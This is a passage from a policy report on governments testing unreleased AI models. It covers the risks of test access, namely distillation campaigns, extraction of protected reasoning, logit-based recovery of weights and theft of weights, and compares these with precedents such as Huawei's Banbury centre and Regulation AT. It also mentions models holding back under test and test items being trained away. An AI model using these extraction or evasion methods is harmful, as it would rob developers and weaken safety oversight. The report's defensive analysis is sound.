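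The partner still has to trust the home institute to use the right version of the model and to make a serious effort at elicitation, which usually takes several rounds. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests trying a few tasks by hand, using 70% to 80% of the tasks to improve the instructions and settings, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. To do this itself, the partner has to wait for transcripts after each round, revise its instructions and send them back. That might work in a month, but in a week the partner may get only one attempt. It could leave the elicitation to the home institute, but then the result would depend on that institute's skill and on how much of its limited testing time it was willing to give up.

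The arrangement has greater drawbacks when the tests are secret. Governments keep test questions private partly because a model that has seen them in training may score higher than it should, and partly because some questions are dangerous in themselves. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible about evaluations, but would hold back datasets on weapons and cyberattacks and details of how testers got around a model's safeguards.

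If the developer hosts the model, the partner's test questions reach the developer's servers whether the partner queries the model directly or goes through the home institute. If the partner sends its tests to the institute, the home government can read them too. A partner might accept this for a test of Kiswahili, but it would be much more reluctant to send hacking tests modelled on its own government networks, because another state could learn from them where those networks are weak.

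The partner can withhold some of the material. If the questions have short answers, it can keep the answer key and do the scoring itself. This doesn't work for many hacking puzzles, in which the model has to find text hidden in a practice computer system, because the partner has to send the system with the answer inside it. The partner could also send similar but less sensitive tasks and save the secret ones until the model is public, but those results would come too late to influence the release. If it does send the secret questions, it may have to retire them and pay experts to write new ones for the next model.

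## What can leak when another government can query or hold the model?

A partner government that doesn't want to rely on reports or hand its tests to the home institute has to query the model itself or hold a copy. Charnock and colleagues consider it unlikely that outside testers would leak a developer's secrets, but testers can also lose secrets by accident or to thieves. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* ranks the threats to remote testing by the skill and intent each requires. Accidentally posting an access key publicly requires neither, while breaking into the testers' systems to steal the weights requires the resources of a state.

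### News that the model exists

Officials, lawyers and technicians learn of an unreleased model through the request for access, before anyone has run a test. Competitors can react quickly to such news. The Chinese developer MiniMax was collecting answers from Anthropic's Claude models when Anthropic released a new one. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its queries to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A competitor that heard about a model months before its release could change its own research plans or bring forward a launch.

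News of a coming model is more useful to a foreign intelligence service if it includes test results. If the service learns that the model is very good at finding flaws in a certain kind of software, it has a reason to exploit the flaws it already knows about before somebody fixes them. Charnock and colleagues also point out that testers who work on several companies' models may unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another. AI institutes face this risk because they test models from competing developers.

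### Use of the model under cover of testing

Testing a model's hacking ability on real software can reveal flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, whereas a test on a practice system with a planted flaw produces only a score. Testers have good reason to include real software, because the model's training data may have included descriptions of well-known flaws. The government can report any new flaws to the maker or pass them to its own hackers, and the AI developer can't control which it does.

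The developer can read the queries but may not be able to tell which ones are genuine tests. A test of 500 hacking tasks with 20 attempts at each produces 10,000 attempts. If one in a hundred targets a replica of a system that the government wants to break into, those 100 attempts are mixed in with 9,900 genuine ones, and a replica looks much like any other practice system.

Testing a model's hacking skills can look much like trying to copy them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, built hacking puzzles from public lists of software flaws and had another American company's leading model solve them. Anthropic describes this as an attempt to copy the model's hacking skills, but AI institutes test models with the same kind of puzzle. Zhipu had first tried Anthropic's Fable model and gave up because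 the safeguards spoiled its results. A government with a reduced-safeguard version would not face that obstacle.

State hackers already find ordinary models very useful. Anthropic describes a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. It had access only to models on general sale, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models. An unreleased model without refusals would presumably be more useful to such a group.

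An honest tester may also lose control of its access. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Someone who stole a government tester's key could use the unreleased model with its safeguards weakened.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar answers. The teacher can also grade the student's answers or write practice tasks for it. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities for much less than they cost to develop, though it isn't an exact copy.

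In 2026, Anthropic published counts of the exchanges (each a request and its answer) that it believes Chinese developers collected from Claude for this purpose.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed in February | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
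| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June the company attributed 28.8 million exchanges since April to Alibaba, according to The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* (2026). That period overlaps with the later one covered by the other Alibaba figure, so the two figures can't be added together.

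These are accusations by a competitor. Anthropic could count the exchanges in its own logs but had to infer who was behind them from network addresses and other technical traces. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). OpenAI disclosed a campaign against its own models in September and linked part of it to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, as Johnson noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

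The American government supports the general accusation. In a joint advisory on distillation from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies that they say have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' logs, so the advisory isn't necessarily independent confirmation. Token counts also don't measure how much the companies' own models improved.

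A government test is much smaller than Alibaba's campaign, but it may still produce enough exchanges to be useful for distillation. In a hacking test, the model runs a command, reads the result and tries again. If each of the 10,000 attempts takes 15 exchanges, the test produces 150,000 exchanges, about as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring large gains in coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the later campaigns collected, though it doesn't give a number. A distilled model doesn't inherit the original model's safeguards, and Anthropic also found that it can help with dangerous biology or hacking even if the exchanges contained little about either.

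Testers also get better material than customers do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that a model's reasoning can reveal information that the final answer leaves out and help others reproduce the model's abilities. In the company's tests for *Combatting adversarial distillation*, student models trained on a teacher model's exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries of it, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI therefore tries to keep the exact reasoning from customers. In its internal tests, attackers extracted protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0% of the time, but from GPT-6.2 Astra only 0.2%.

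Government testers need the model's exact reasoning because it can show that the model suspects a test or is holding back. O'Shei objects to hiding this reasoning even from ordinary customers, since it often contains the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. But a government that receives it openly has the material that distillers work hard to extract.

Testing can also trigger developers' defences against distillation. Anthropic looks for a very large number of similar prompts on a few subjects. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* lists OpenAI's warning signs, which include users who score the model's answers or try to extract its reasoning. A tester who runs 500 tasks 20 times each and scores the results would match several of these signs. The developer could exempt the tester's account, but would then be less likely to notice if the tester, or a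 thief with the tester's key, was distilling the model.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. If a developer mistook a government tester for a distiller and did this, the model would look weaker than it is, and the tester might not find out.

By September 2026, Anthropic had not seen any distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the general public. Restricting access to a small group therefore seems to have worked so far, but it becomes harder to sustain with each government that joins.

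### Output probabilities

The probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, which help testers estimate success rates, also reveal part of the model's design.

At each step, a typical language model summarises the text so far in an internal list of numbers, *h*. The length of this list is the model's width. To choose the next token, the model multiplies *h* by a fixed table of numbers, the matrix *W*. The result, *s = Wh*, is a list of scores, one for every token in the model's vocabulary.

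Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the width is 10,000. Each list of scores has 100,000 entries, but every list is a mix of the same 10,000 columns of the matrix in different amounts. However many prompts a tester sends, the lists can vary in at most 10,000 independent directions. A tester who collects enough lists can count these directions and so learn the width. Similarly, someone who analysed enough prints from a four-ink printer could work out that it had four inks, even though it can produce millions of colours.

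Turning the model's scores into probabilities hides very little, because the logarithm of each probability is the token's score minus a number that is the same for all tokens at that step. Subtracting that number adds at most one direction to the count.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, whose work Charnock and colleagues cite, showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that querying a commercial model can reveal some of its weights. For less than $20 in queries, they recovered the entire final matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada (width 1,024) and Babbage (width 2,048), apart from a mathematical ambiguity that doesn't affect the outputs. They also found the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

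This leak is small compared with losing all the weights. In the example above, the final matrix has one billion entries, which would be 0.1% of a model with one trillion parameters, and nobody could run the model with that part alone. But the width helps a competitor estimate how large the model is and what it costs to run. Probabilities also make distillation more efficient, because the student model can learn from the probabilities the teacher model assigned to alternative tokens as well as from the token it produced. A developer that has restricted its customers' access to this information would have to give it to a government that wanted the middle of Charnock and colleagues' three access levels.

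### The weights, and what a limit on outgoing data can protect

Anyone who obtains the weights can do all of the above without the developer's logs, filters or query limits. The files can be copied in minutes over a fast connection. For example, a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, copying it would take 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

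The text from a test is far smaller than the weights. If the model writes 10,000 tokens in each of the 10,000 attempts, it produces 100 million tokens. At roughly four characters of English per token, that is about 400 megabytes, or 1/2,500 of the size of the weights.

One defence is to limit how much data can leave the system that runs the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* recommends such limits because they make large thefts slower and easier to notice. The table shows the effect of a limit of one gigabyte a day, assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange for Alibaba's campaign and two bytes for each score.

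| What leaves | Size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at one gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the text from the test | 400 megabytes | Under a second | About 10 hours |
| Text from 151 million exchanges, as in Alibaba's campaign | About 600 gigabytes | About 8 minutes | About 600 days |
| The weights | 1 terabyte | About 13 minutes | 1,000 days |
| Scores for all 100,000 possible tokens at every step of the test | 20 terabytes | About 4.5 hours | About 55 years |

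The limit hinders theft of the weights without hindering honest testers, who have no need to move a terabyte. A thief could shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely, but copying even a half-size file would take well over a year, giving the developer a long time to notice.

The same limit can't prevent distillation from the amount of text a test produces, because a distiller wants the same text that an honest tester takes home. It would have greatly slowed a campaign like Alibaba's, but smaller collections are also useful for distillation. A developer could set the limit below 400 megabytes for the whole test, but testers would then have to leave most of the answers behind and take away little more than scores.

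A strict limit also hinders some legitimate work. A full set of scores is 20 times the size of the weights (last row), so testers who want all of them would have to analyse them on the developer's side.

All of this assumes that the weights stay with the developer. If the partner government holds a copy, the limit has to be on the government's own network, and thieves can target whichever site has weaker defences. A dishonest employee could also bypass the network by copying the weights onto a pocket-sized drive, which can hold a terabyte.

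### The tester's secrets in the developer's logs

Queries also expose the government that sends them, because developers log and study the questions. Anthropic recently reviewed 30 days of activity that it linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company says AI providers see things about real-world threats that even governments don't, and it shares some of its findings with authorities.

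Such logs can contain extremely sensitive material. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One set contained working login details for a Russian government database and came from someone who handled data for an agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. Another came from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police force. Another user, probably connected to the Chinese military, supplied surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether one person was behaving abnormally.

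Those users didn't know that an American company could read their requests. A partner government's testers would know, and could leave out passwords and names, but they would still have to submit their questions. Biology questions could show the developer's staff which pathogens the government worries about, and a hacking test could show them what kind of attack it expects. If some of the questions are classified, the government's own secrecy rules may forbid its testers from entering them into a foreign company's system.

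The timing and volume of queries can reveal plans too. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model the campaign was meant to improve, and confirmed the timing against the company's public product plans. A burst of questions from a government account about power station control software might be just as informative. People other than the developer may also see the queries. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* warns that if several teams share a testing environment, a configuration error can expose one team's data to the others.

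The developer needs these logs to spot misuse, but the government would prefer that it keep none. Anthropic considers some record-keeping necessary for safe access to its models in biology, and it lists the abuse of accounts with no data retention among the ways state-linked researchers got around its controls. The government could avoid the logging by running a copy of the weights on its own servers, but then the developer would have no record of how the government used the model.

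If the questions leak, later tests become less reliable. Suppose a model can solve 30% of 500 tasks without having seen them. If 100 of the 500 enter its training data with their solutions, and it then solves all 100, it will solve about 220 tasks and score 44%. A developer could cause this by accident if it trains on stored queries.

A leak can also push a score down. A developer that knew 100 of the questions could train the model to refuse exactly those. The model would then score about 24%, but it might still do the same work for someone who worded the request differently. Testers can look for both effects by withholding some questions from all developers and comparing the scores.

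Leaked tests can also make other models more dangerous. Anthropic notes that some distillers use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for their own models to practise on. A leaked hacking test with automatic scoring would give them both tasks of this kind and a way to grade the attempts.

### Temporary and permanent losses

People can stop some of these leaks quickly once they notice them. A developer can cancel a stolen access key in minutes, and a software company can fix a flaw as soon as it learns of it. But if a government has already used the flaw to copy someone's files, it will still have the copies after the fix.

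Commercial distillers are hard to shut out. Anthropic describes networks that replace each banned account with a new fraudulent one, including one that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. A government tester would normally have a few known accounts, so the developer could cut off its access immediately. But if a student model has already trained on the answers, nobody has a practical way to remove their influence.

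The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil. Those gains lose some commercial value when a better model to distil appears, which is presumably why MiniMax switched models so quickly. They cannot be recalled if the developer publishes the distilled model's weights. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish in July 2026.

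If a competitor learns a model's width, the developer can't undo the leak, but the harm is minor and the next model may have a different width. Stolen weights also lose commercial value as newer models appear, but their theft is far worse because the dangerous abilities remain. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon when it was stolen, the copy can still do so years later.

The partner government can replace leaked test questions, but this takes expert time, and the new results can't be cleanly compared with earlier ones. It can also repair the networks whose weak points the questions revealed. However, the developer's staff, and anyone they have told, will still know which threats the government was worried about.

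## How have regulators examined medicines, source code and trading algorithms directly?

Regulators sometimes examine a product themselves instead of reading about it. This is riskier for the company when the product is also its secret, which is usually true of source code but mostly not of a medicine tablet.

### Samples of medicines

European countries have state laboratories, called official medicines control laboratories, that test medicines independently of the manufacturers. EU law allows a country to require such a test before a batch of a vaccine, or of a medicine made from human blood or plasma, goes on sale. The laboratory analyses the batch and reviews documents about it, in addition to the manufacturer's own routine tests, according to the Belgian health institute Sciensano. If the results are satisfactory, the authorities issue a certificate that the other member states must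 recognise.

The laboratories have worked as a network since 1994 (Keitel, *Independent control contributes to ensuring vaccine quality*). The network's procedure includes standard templates for the certificates (EDQM, 2024). Each certificate covers one batch, so the next batch needs a new test. A certificate for an AI model would similarly have to name the exact version.

Testing a tablet reveals few secrets because the company isn't hiding what is in it. A patent usually discloses the active molecule, the leaflet in the box lists the other ingredients, and competitors can buy a tablet and analyse it themselves. Most of the secrets are in the manufacturing process, such as the conditions of each reaction and the way the maker removes impurities. A laboratory can measure the remaining impurities and perhaps guess at some of the steps, but it can't work out the whole process from the tablet.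 Testing also uses up much of the sample.

This reasoning fails for some biological materials because they can reproduce. The measles vaccine contains a weakened living virus, and a laboratory with suitable cells could grow more of it from a vial. The manufacturer's seed stock, the stored virus from which it starts each batch, is even more valuable. A rival who obtained it would still have to learn to grow it consistently and get the vaccine approved, but could skip years of development. A rival would gain less from a sample of other biological medicines, such as antibodies. An antibody is a protein that can't copy itself, so the rival has to engineer new cells to produce it, and the result usually differs slightly from the original.

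A copy of a model's weights is more like the seed stock than the tablet, since whoever has it can easily make more.

Batch testing also differs from AI testing because a regulator has usually already approved the medicines for sale, so a request for a sample doesn't reveal that a secret product exists.

### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Source code is the version of a program that people write and can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the version that the machine runs. Companies often sell the binary and keep the source code secret, so an examiner who reads it has access to the secret.

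Britain arranged large-scale direct examination of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company that supplied British telephone and broadband networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the government. Its staff examined Huawei products for security flaws and reported to the government and the network operators.

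Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). In November 2020 the centre moved to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, whose indirect parent was also Huawei. The code therefore never had to leave the Huawei group for people vetted by the British government to read it.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes several government safeguards for the centre's independence. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, approved the programme of work and decided which products mattered for national security. It also sponsored staff for the same level of security clearance that members of the intelligence services need. The head of the NCSC chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Each year the accounting firm Ernst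 & Young checked whether the centre could run its finances, hiring and reporting without undue influence from Huawei's headquarters.

The audit for 2020 was favourable, but it found some lapses. The letter authorising the centre's director to manage money and staff expired on 20 December, and Huawei did not immediately issue a new one. Huawei was also late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested. The board accepted that the delays had done no harm. But a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's choice of products, and the board insisted that no contract or negotiation should unduly limit that choice.

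The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year, despite the pandemic. Ownership by Huawei did not stop it from criticising the company:

- In 2019, the board reported "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security, though it did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks, as Li and Soo, in *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state*, reported.
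- The next report discussed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use. The board had still seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its planned reforms, according to Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*.
- For 2020, the board found that Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported that year, but it saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of the company's engineering.

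These reports are good evidence that outsiders can examine a foreign company's secret code and publish unwelcome conclusions. They also show that examiners can find faults for years without the company correcting the causes. In 2018, for example, the board and the operators said it was unacceptable for Huawei's equipment to rely on an outdated operating system over the long term. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced about half of the affected circuit boards, and a quarter still needed work.

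The United States also disrupted the arrangement when it put Huawei's British subsidiary, including the centre, on a trade blacklist in May 2019. This reduced the centre's productivity, and the transfer to the new company was the only way to keep the centre running. After the United States tightened the rules in May 2020, the NCSC worried that it and the centre could no longer give enough assurance about some products, and it advised operators to stop buying them.

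### Matching the code to the network

The centre's hardest problem was showing that the source code it inspected was the code running in British networks. Without that proof, Huawei could in principle have given the centre clean source code and the operators different software, either deliberately or by mistake.

The solution, called binary equivalence, is for the examiners to compile the source code themselves and compare the resulting binary with the one installed in the operators' equipment. If the two are identical, the installed program came from the inspected code. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes the aim that the centre should be able to show this equivalence routinely.

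This is hard because compiling the same source code twice can produce different files. The compiler may insert the date, include the names of folders on the programmer's computer or process the files in a different order. Another version of the compiler may translate the same line into different instructions. The NCSC therefore wanted Huawei to make its builds repeatable, so that the same source code would always produce the same binary. In 2020, HCSEC's tenth year, Huawei supplied eight product builds that HCSEC could easily link to the products in use, with any differences easily explained. Huawei also promised binary equivalence for official releases of all the network products it sold to Britain from that December, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board.

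Governments that test an AI model before release need to know that the public will get the same model. Weights are simpler to compare than source code in one respect, because they do not need to be compiled. A standard program can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each copy of the weights. If even one number differs between the copies, the hashes will almost certainly differ.

Confirming that the fingerprint is genuine is harder. British operators had Huawei's binaries inside their own equipment, but users of an AI service normally receive only its answers. The developer would therefore have to calculate the public model's fingerprint on its own servers, and the testers would have to trust the result. One possible solution is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about the software it is running.

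Matching weights also wouldn't be enough, since a different system prompt or filter can change how a model with the same weights behaves. If the developer retrained the model to make a reduced-safeguard version for testers, that version's weights would differ from the public model's even if the developer was honest. The testers would then need evidence of how the developer produced one version from the other.

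### Microsoft's reading rooms

Microsoft lets governments read its source code without giving them a copy to keep. It started its Government Security Program in January 2003, offering national governments controlled access to Windows source code (Microsoft, 2003). The program now includes over 40 countries and international organisations, represented by more than 100 agencies, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*.

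Participants can browse and search the code through Microsoft's secure, read-only web portal. For closer inspection, they can visit one of four transparency centres. Microsoft opened several of these after Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013. Many governments then suspected that American software contained back doors, hidden ways for intelligence agencies to get in.

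Fortune's *How Microsoft Is Trying to Calm Fears About Spy ‘Back Doors’* (2016), a Reuters report, describes Microsoft's centre in Brasília. Visitors can't take electronics into the viewing room. They read copies of the source code on computers connected only to local servers, and Microsoft later deletes the copies. They can use some software tools, but when the centre opened it was unclear whether they could run the deep analysis needed to find back doors.

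This matters because Microsoft's email and server products have as many as 50 million lines of code. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than 1,700 working days, or about seven years. So visitors have to rely on tools or check only the parts that worry them most. A Microsoft director said that governments could verify for themselves that there were no back doors, but that seems too strong a claim for a visit like this. If visitors can't compile the code either, they face the same matching problem as the examiners in Banbury.

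The program suits Microsoft because the company decides which governments qualify and what they can see. Most of the products are also already on the market, so an invitation doesn't reveal an upcoming launch. But as with Huawei, the material that visitors inspect is secret, and Microsoft has run the program for more than two decades, so other companies might accept something similar.

### Common Criteria

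A government can also rely on a laboratory to examine a product on its behalf. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products this way. The company first writes down what the product is supposed to protect and against whom. A licensed laboratory then tests the product against that description, and a national authority checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Windows 2000 had such a certificate when Microsoft started its program for governments.

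More than 30 countries accept one another's certificates under a recognition arrangement, so a company can show its product to one laboratory rather than to each government.

However, the arrangement covers only part of the standard. Common Criteria has seven general assurance levels, and laboratories start to examine source code at the fourth level. Since 2014, countries have had to recognise certificates only up to the second level, or certificates based on requirements that they developed together for a type of product. Some European countries also recognise one another's certificates at higher levels. Outside such groups, the certificates that countries must accept are usually based on less access to the company's secrets.

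An international certificate for AI models might have the same limit. Governments might accept each other's results from standard queries long before they trusted each other's judgement on a model's internals. The certificate would also cover only the dangers listed in the description. A product can pass a Common Criteria evaluation and still have a kind of flaw that nobody thought to list. Similarly, a model that passed a test for help with biological weapons could still help with hacking if nobody had tested for that.

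### Regulation AT

Microsoft invited governments to look at its source code, and Huawei agreed to let British examiners look at its code. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives markets, tried to require access to trading algorithms by law but failed.

Trading firms use algorithms that place orders automatically, often within fractions of a second. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share and futures prices rapidly plunged and recovered. Two years later, a coding error cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in December 2015 to reduce such risks. Most of it concerned safeguards on orders and the registration of firms, but one provision would have made firms keep their source code in a repository and open it for inspection like their other business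 records.

Source code is usually an automated trader's most valuable asset, according to Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016). Firms also worried that hackers would steal it from government servers, according to WilmerHale's *CFTC Revises Proposed Reg AT* (2016). The CFTC could already obtain code with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, and many firms wanted subpoenas to remain the only way it could get the code.

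The advocacy group Better Markets supported the proposal because it would let regulators examine the code after a disruption. Otherwise, the group argued, regulators faced the "impossible task" of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone. Other commenters doubted that the CFTC's staff would understand the code. Several pointed out that investigators often can't explain a strange trade from the code alone, because the cause may have been a particular price or a changed setting. They might also need log files, which record what the system did and when.

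The CFTC voted two to one in November 2016 to revise the proposal. It said in *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) that some commenters had misread the original, which never required firms to submit all their code for central storage. It still changed the conditions for access and extended the proposal to cover log files.

| | Proposal of 2015 | Revision of 2016 | After the withdrawal in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
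| How the CFTC could get the code | Inspection, as for other business records | A subpoena or a "special call" for market oversight, each with the commissioners' approval | A subpoena |
| What firms would have to keep | Source code and a history of changes | Source code and, if firms produce them anyway, records of changes and log files | Nothing new under this proposal |

The revised text also mentioned possible ways to protect the code, such as having staff read it at the firm's offices or on computers without a network connection. The CFTC did not write these protections into the rule.

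Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo voted against the revision. He argued that a firm can challenge a subpoena's scope, timing and manner, but would have no say over a special call (Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*). The rule didn't prohibit the oversight staff from passing the code to the enforcement staff, who would otherwise need a subpoena. He also objected that a special call wouldn't be faster, because the commissioners had to vote on either procedure.

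Giancarlo illustrated the risk to secrecy with a case that another financial regulator had disclosed a week before the vote. A former employee had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives before retiring and could not find them. Giancarlo wanted the rule itself to limit staff to reading code at the owner's premises or on offline computers, and to require the CFTC to return it afterwards.

The CFTC withdrew the whole Regulation AT proposal in 2020 by three votes to two. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) ruled out pursuing proposals that would force firms to disclose source code without a subpoena. The CFTC instead proposed three broad principles, under which exchanges would have to prevent and limit disruptions, control the risks of electronic orders and report serious incidents. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz, who opposed the withdrawal, conceded that parts of Regulation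 AT "may have been a bridge too far".

The proposal failed partly because of the source-code provision, but firms also disliked the registration duties and the detailed rules on safeguards, and the membership of the commission had changed. The dispute over source code is directly relevant to AI because it was about access without a specific suspicion. Nobody denied that the CFTC could demand code when it was investigating possible misconduct. Governments that test an unreleased model usually have no misconduct to investigate, so to compel access they would need the kind of general power that the CFTC failed to get.

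### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Giancarlo also feared that foreign regulators would copy the rule and that it would undermine American objections to Chinese demands for source code. The United States had already tried to restrict such demands through trade agreements.

The Trans-Pacific Partnership contained one of these clauses, and its successor, the CPTPP, kept it after the United States left. Article 14.17, reproduced in Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, bars a member from demanding source code from another member's companies as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using their software. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure, so a government could still demand the code of telephone network equipment, such as the Huawei code that Britain gained access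 to by agreement. The article also allows commercially negotiated contracts to include terms about source code, an exception that IP-Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015) analyses in the original text.

The USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, has a broader ban that also covers algorithms. But Article 19.16, as quoted in The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026*, explicitly lets regulators and courts demand code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The consumer group Public Citizen (2025) notes that they must also have safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

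Canada would probably breach the USMCA if it required every American developer to deposit its source code before selling a model there. If a Canadian regulator demanded the code while examining one particular model, the exception would probably apply. The Monitor's warning that the article could impede AI regulation is therefore most plausible for rules that apply to every developer in advance.

These clauses may not cover what AI testers most want. A government could probably require query access without breaching either agreement, because query access doesn't reveal source code. It is less clear whether the clauses cover model weights, which come from training and aren't written as code. The trade-compliance association ICPA lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible results of the current USMCA review. However, it had found no comprehensive American or Mexican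 proposal on digital trade in published government texts (ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*).

The clauses also protect only companies from member countries. The United States is not in the CPTPP, so that agreement gives an American developer little protection against a demand from Britain or Japan. The EU belongs to neither agreement and has given itself the power to demand source code and weights.

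### Viewing rooms, vetted staff and certificates for AI

A developer could copy Microsoft's reading rooms fairly directly. Testers from a partner government would leave their electronics outside a secure room and use the model there on an offline computer or a closed connection. But AI testers usually want to take away thousands of answers, whereas someone who finds a back door in Windows can describe it in a few lines. The testers could leave the answers in the room and keep only the scores, but then they couldn't recheck the scores. On-site work is also easy to interrupt. During the pandemic, lockdowns cut the time that the staff in Banbury had for their core work, which they could do only inside their secure building.

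Governments would also benefit from vetting staff early. Clearance for the Huawei centre typically took six months, and one person was still waiting after a year. A developer may give outside testers a few weeks or less with an unreleased model, so a partner government would need a cleared team before it knew which model the team would test.

The centre's ownership arrangement might also suit AI. An American developer could own a testing centre in a partner country, while the partner government vetted the staff and chose the tests. The developer would keep legal control of the model, and an outside auditor could check that the developer's headquarters didn't interfere. But if the centre stored the weights, the partner government might be able to seize them, so querying a model in the developer's own data centre would be safer.

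Certificates could spare the developer from repeating all this for every government. European countries accept each other's vaccine certificates under a common law, with agreed procedures and forms. AI institutes would need a similar agreement on how to test, and their joint exercises suggest they are still some way from it.

None of these precedents removes the difference between reading code and running it. A skilled reader can find a flaw in ordinary software without running it, because the code contains the instructions that the machine will follow. A language model's abilities are in its weights, and nobody can read a trillion numbers and tell whether the model can plan a cyberattack, so examiners have to run it.

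With much ordinary equipment, a company would lose little by letting a regulator run the product. The Huawei centre received hardware as well as code, but a router in a laboratory only carries test traffic. A trading algorithm is closer to an AI model, because someone who could run it on live prices would see what the firm was about to buy and could buy first. Even the broadest version of the CFTC's source-code provision covered only code and records. Governments that want to query an unreleased model are seeking the equivalent of running the algorithm.

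## How do arms inspectors check an object they are not allowed to see?

Arms inspectors sometimes have to check an object that the inspected country can't show them. A chemical company may keep trade secrets in the building the inspectors want to visit, and nuclear-armed countries keep the design of their warheads secret from nearly everyone. Negotiators and physicists have developed ways to answer an inspector's question without revealing these secrets.

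### Managed access at chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that countries comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Many of the sites they inspect are ordinary factories that make or use chemicals with both civilian and military applications.

Under managed access, the host country and the inspectors negotiate how much the inspectors may see at each place. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment with shrouds, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas. The host can also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a set number of buildings to enter. If they pick 10 of 40 buildings at random and the host has hidden something in four, they have a 70% chance of opening at least one of those four, and the host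 can't know in advance which buildings to clean up.

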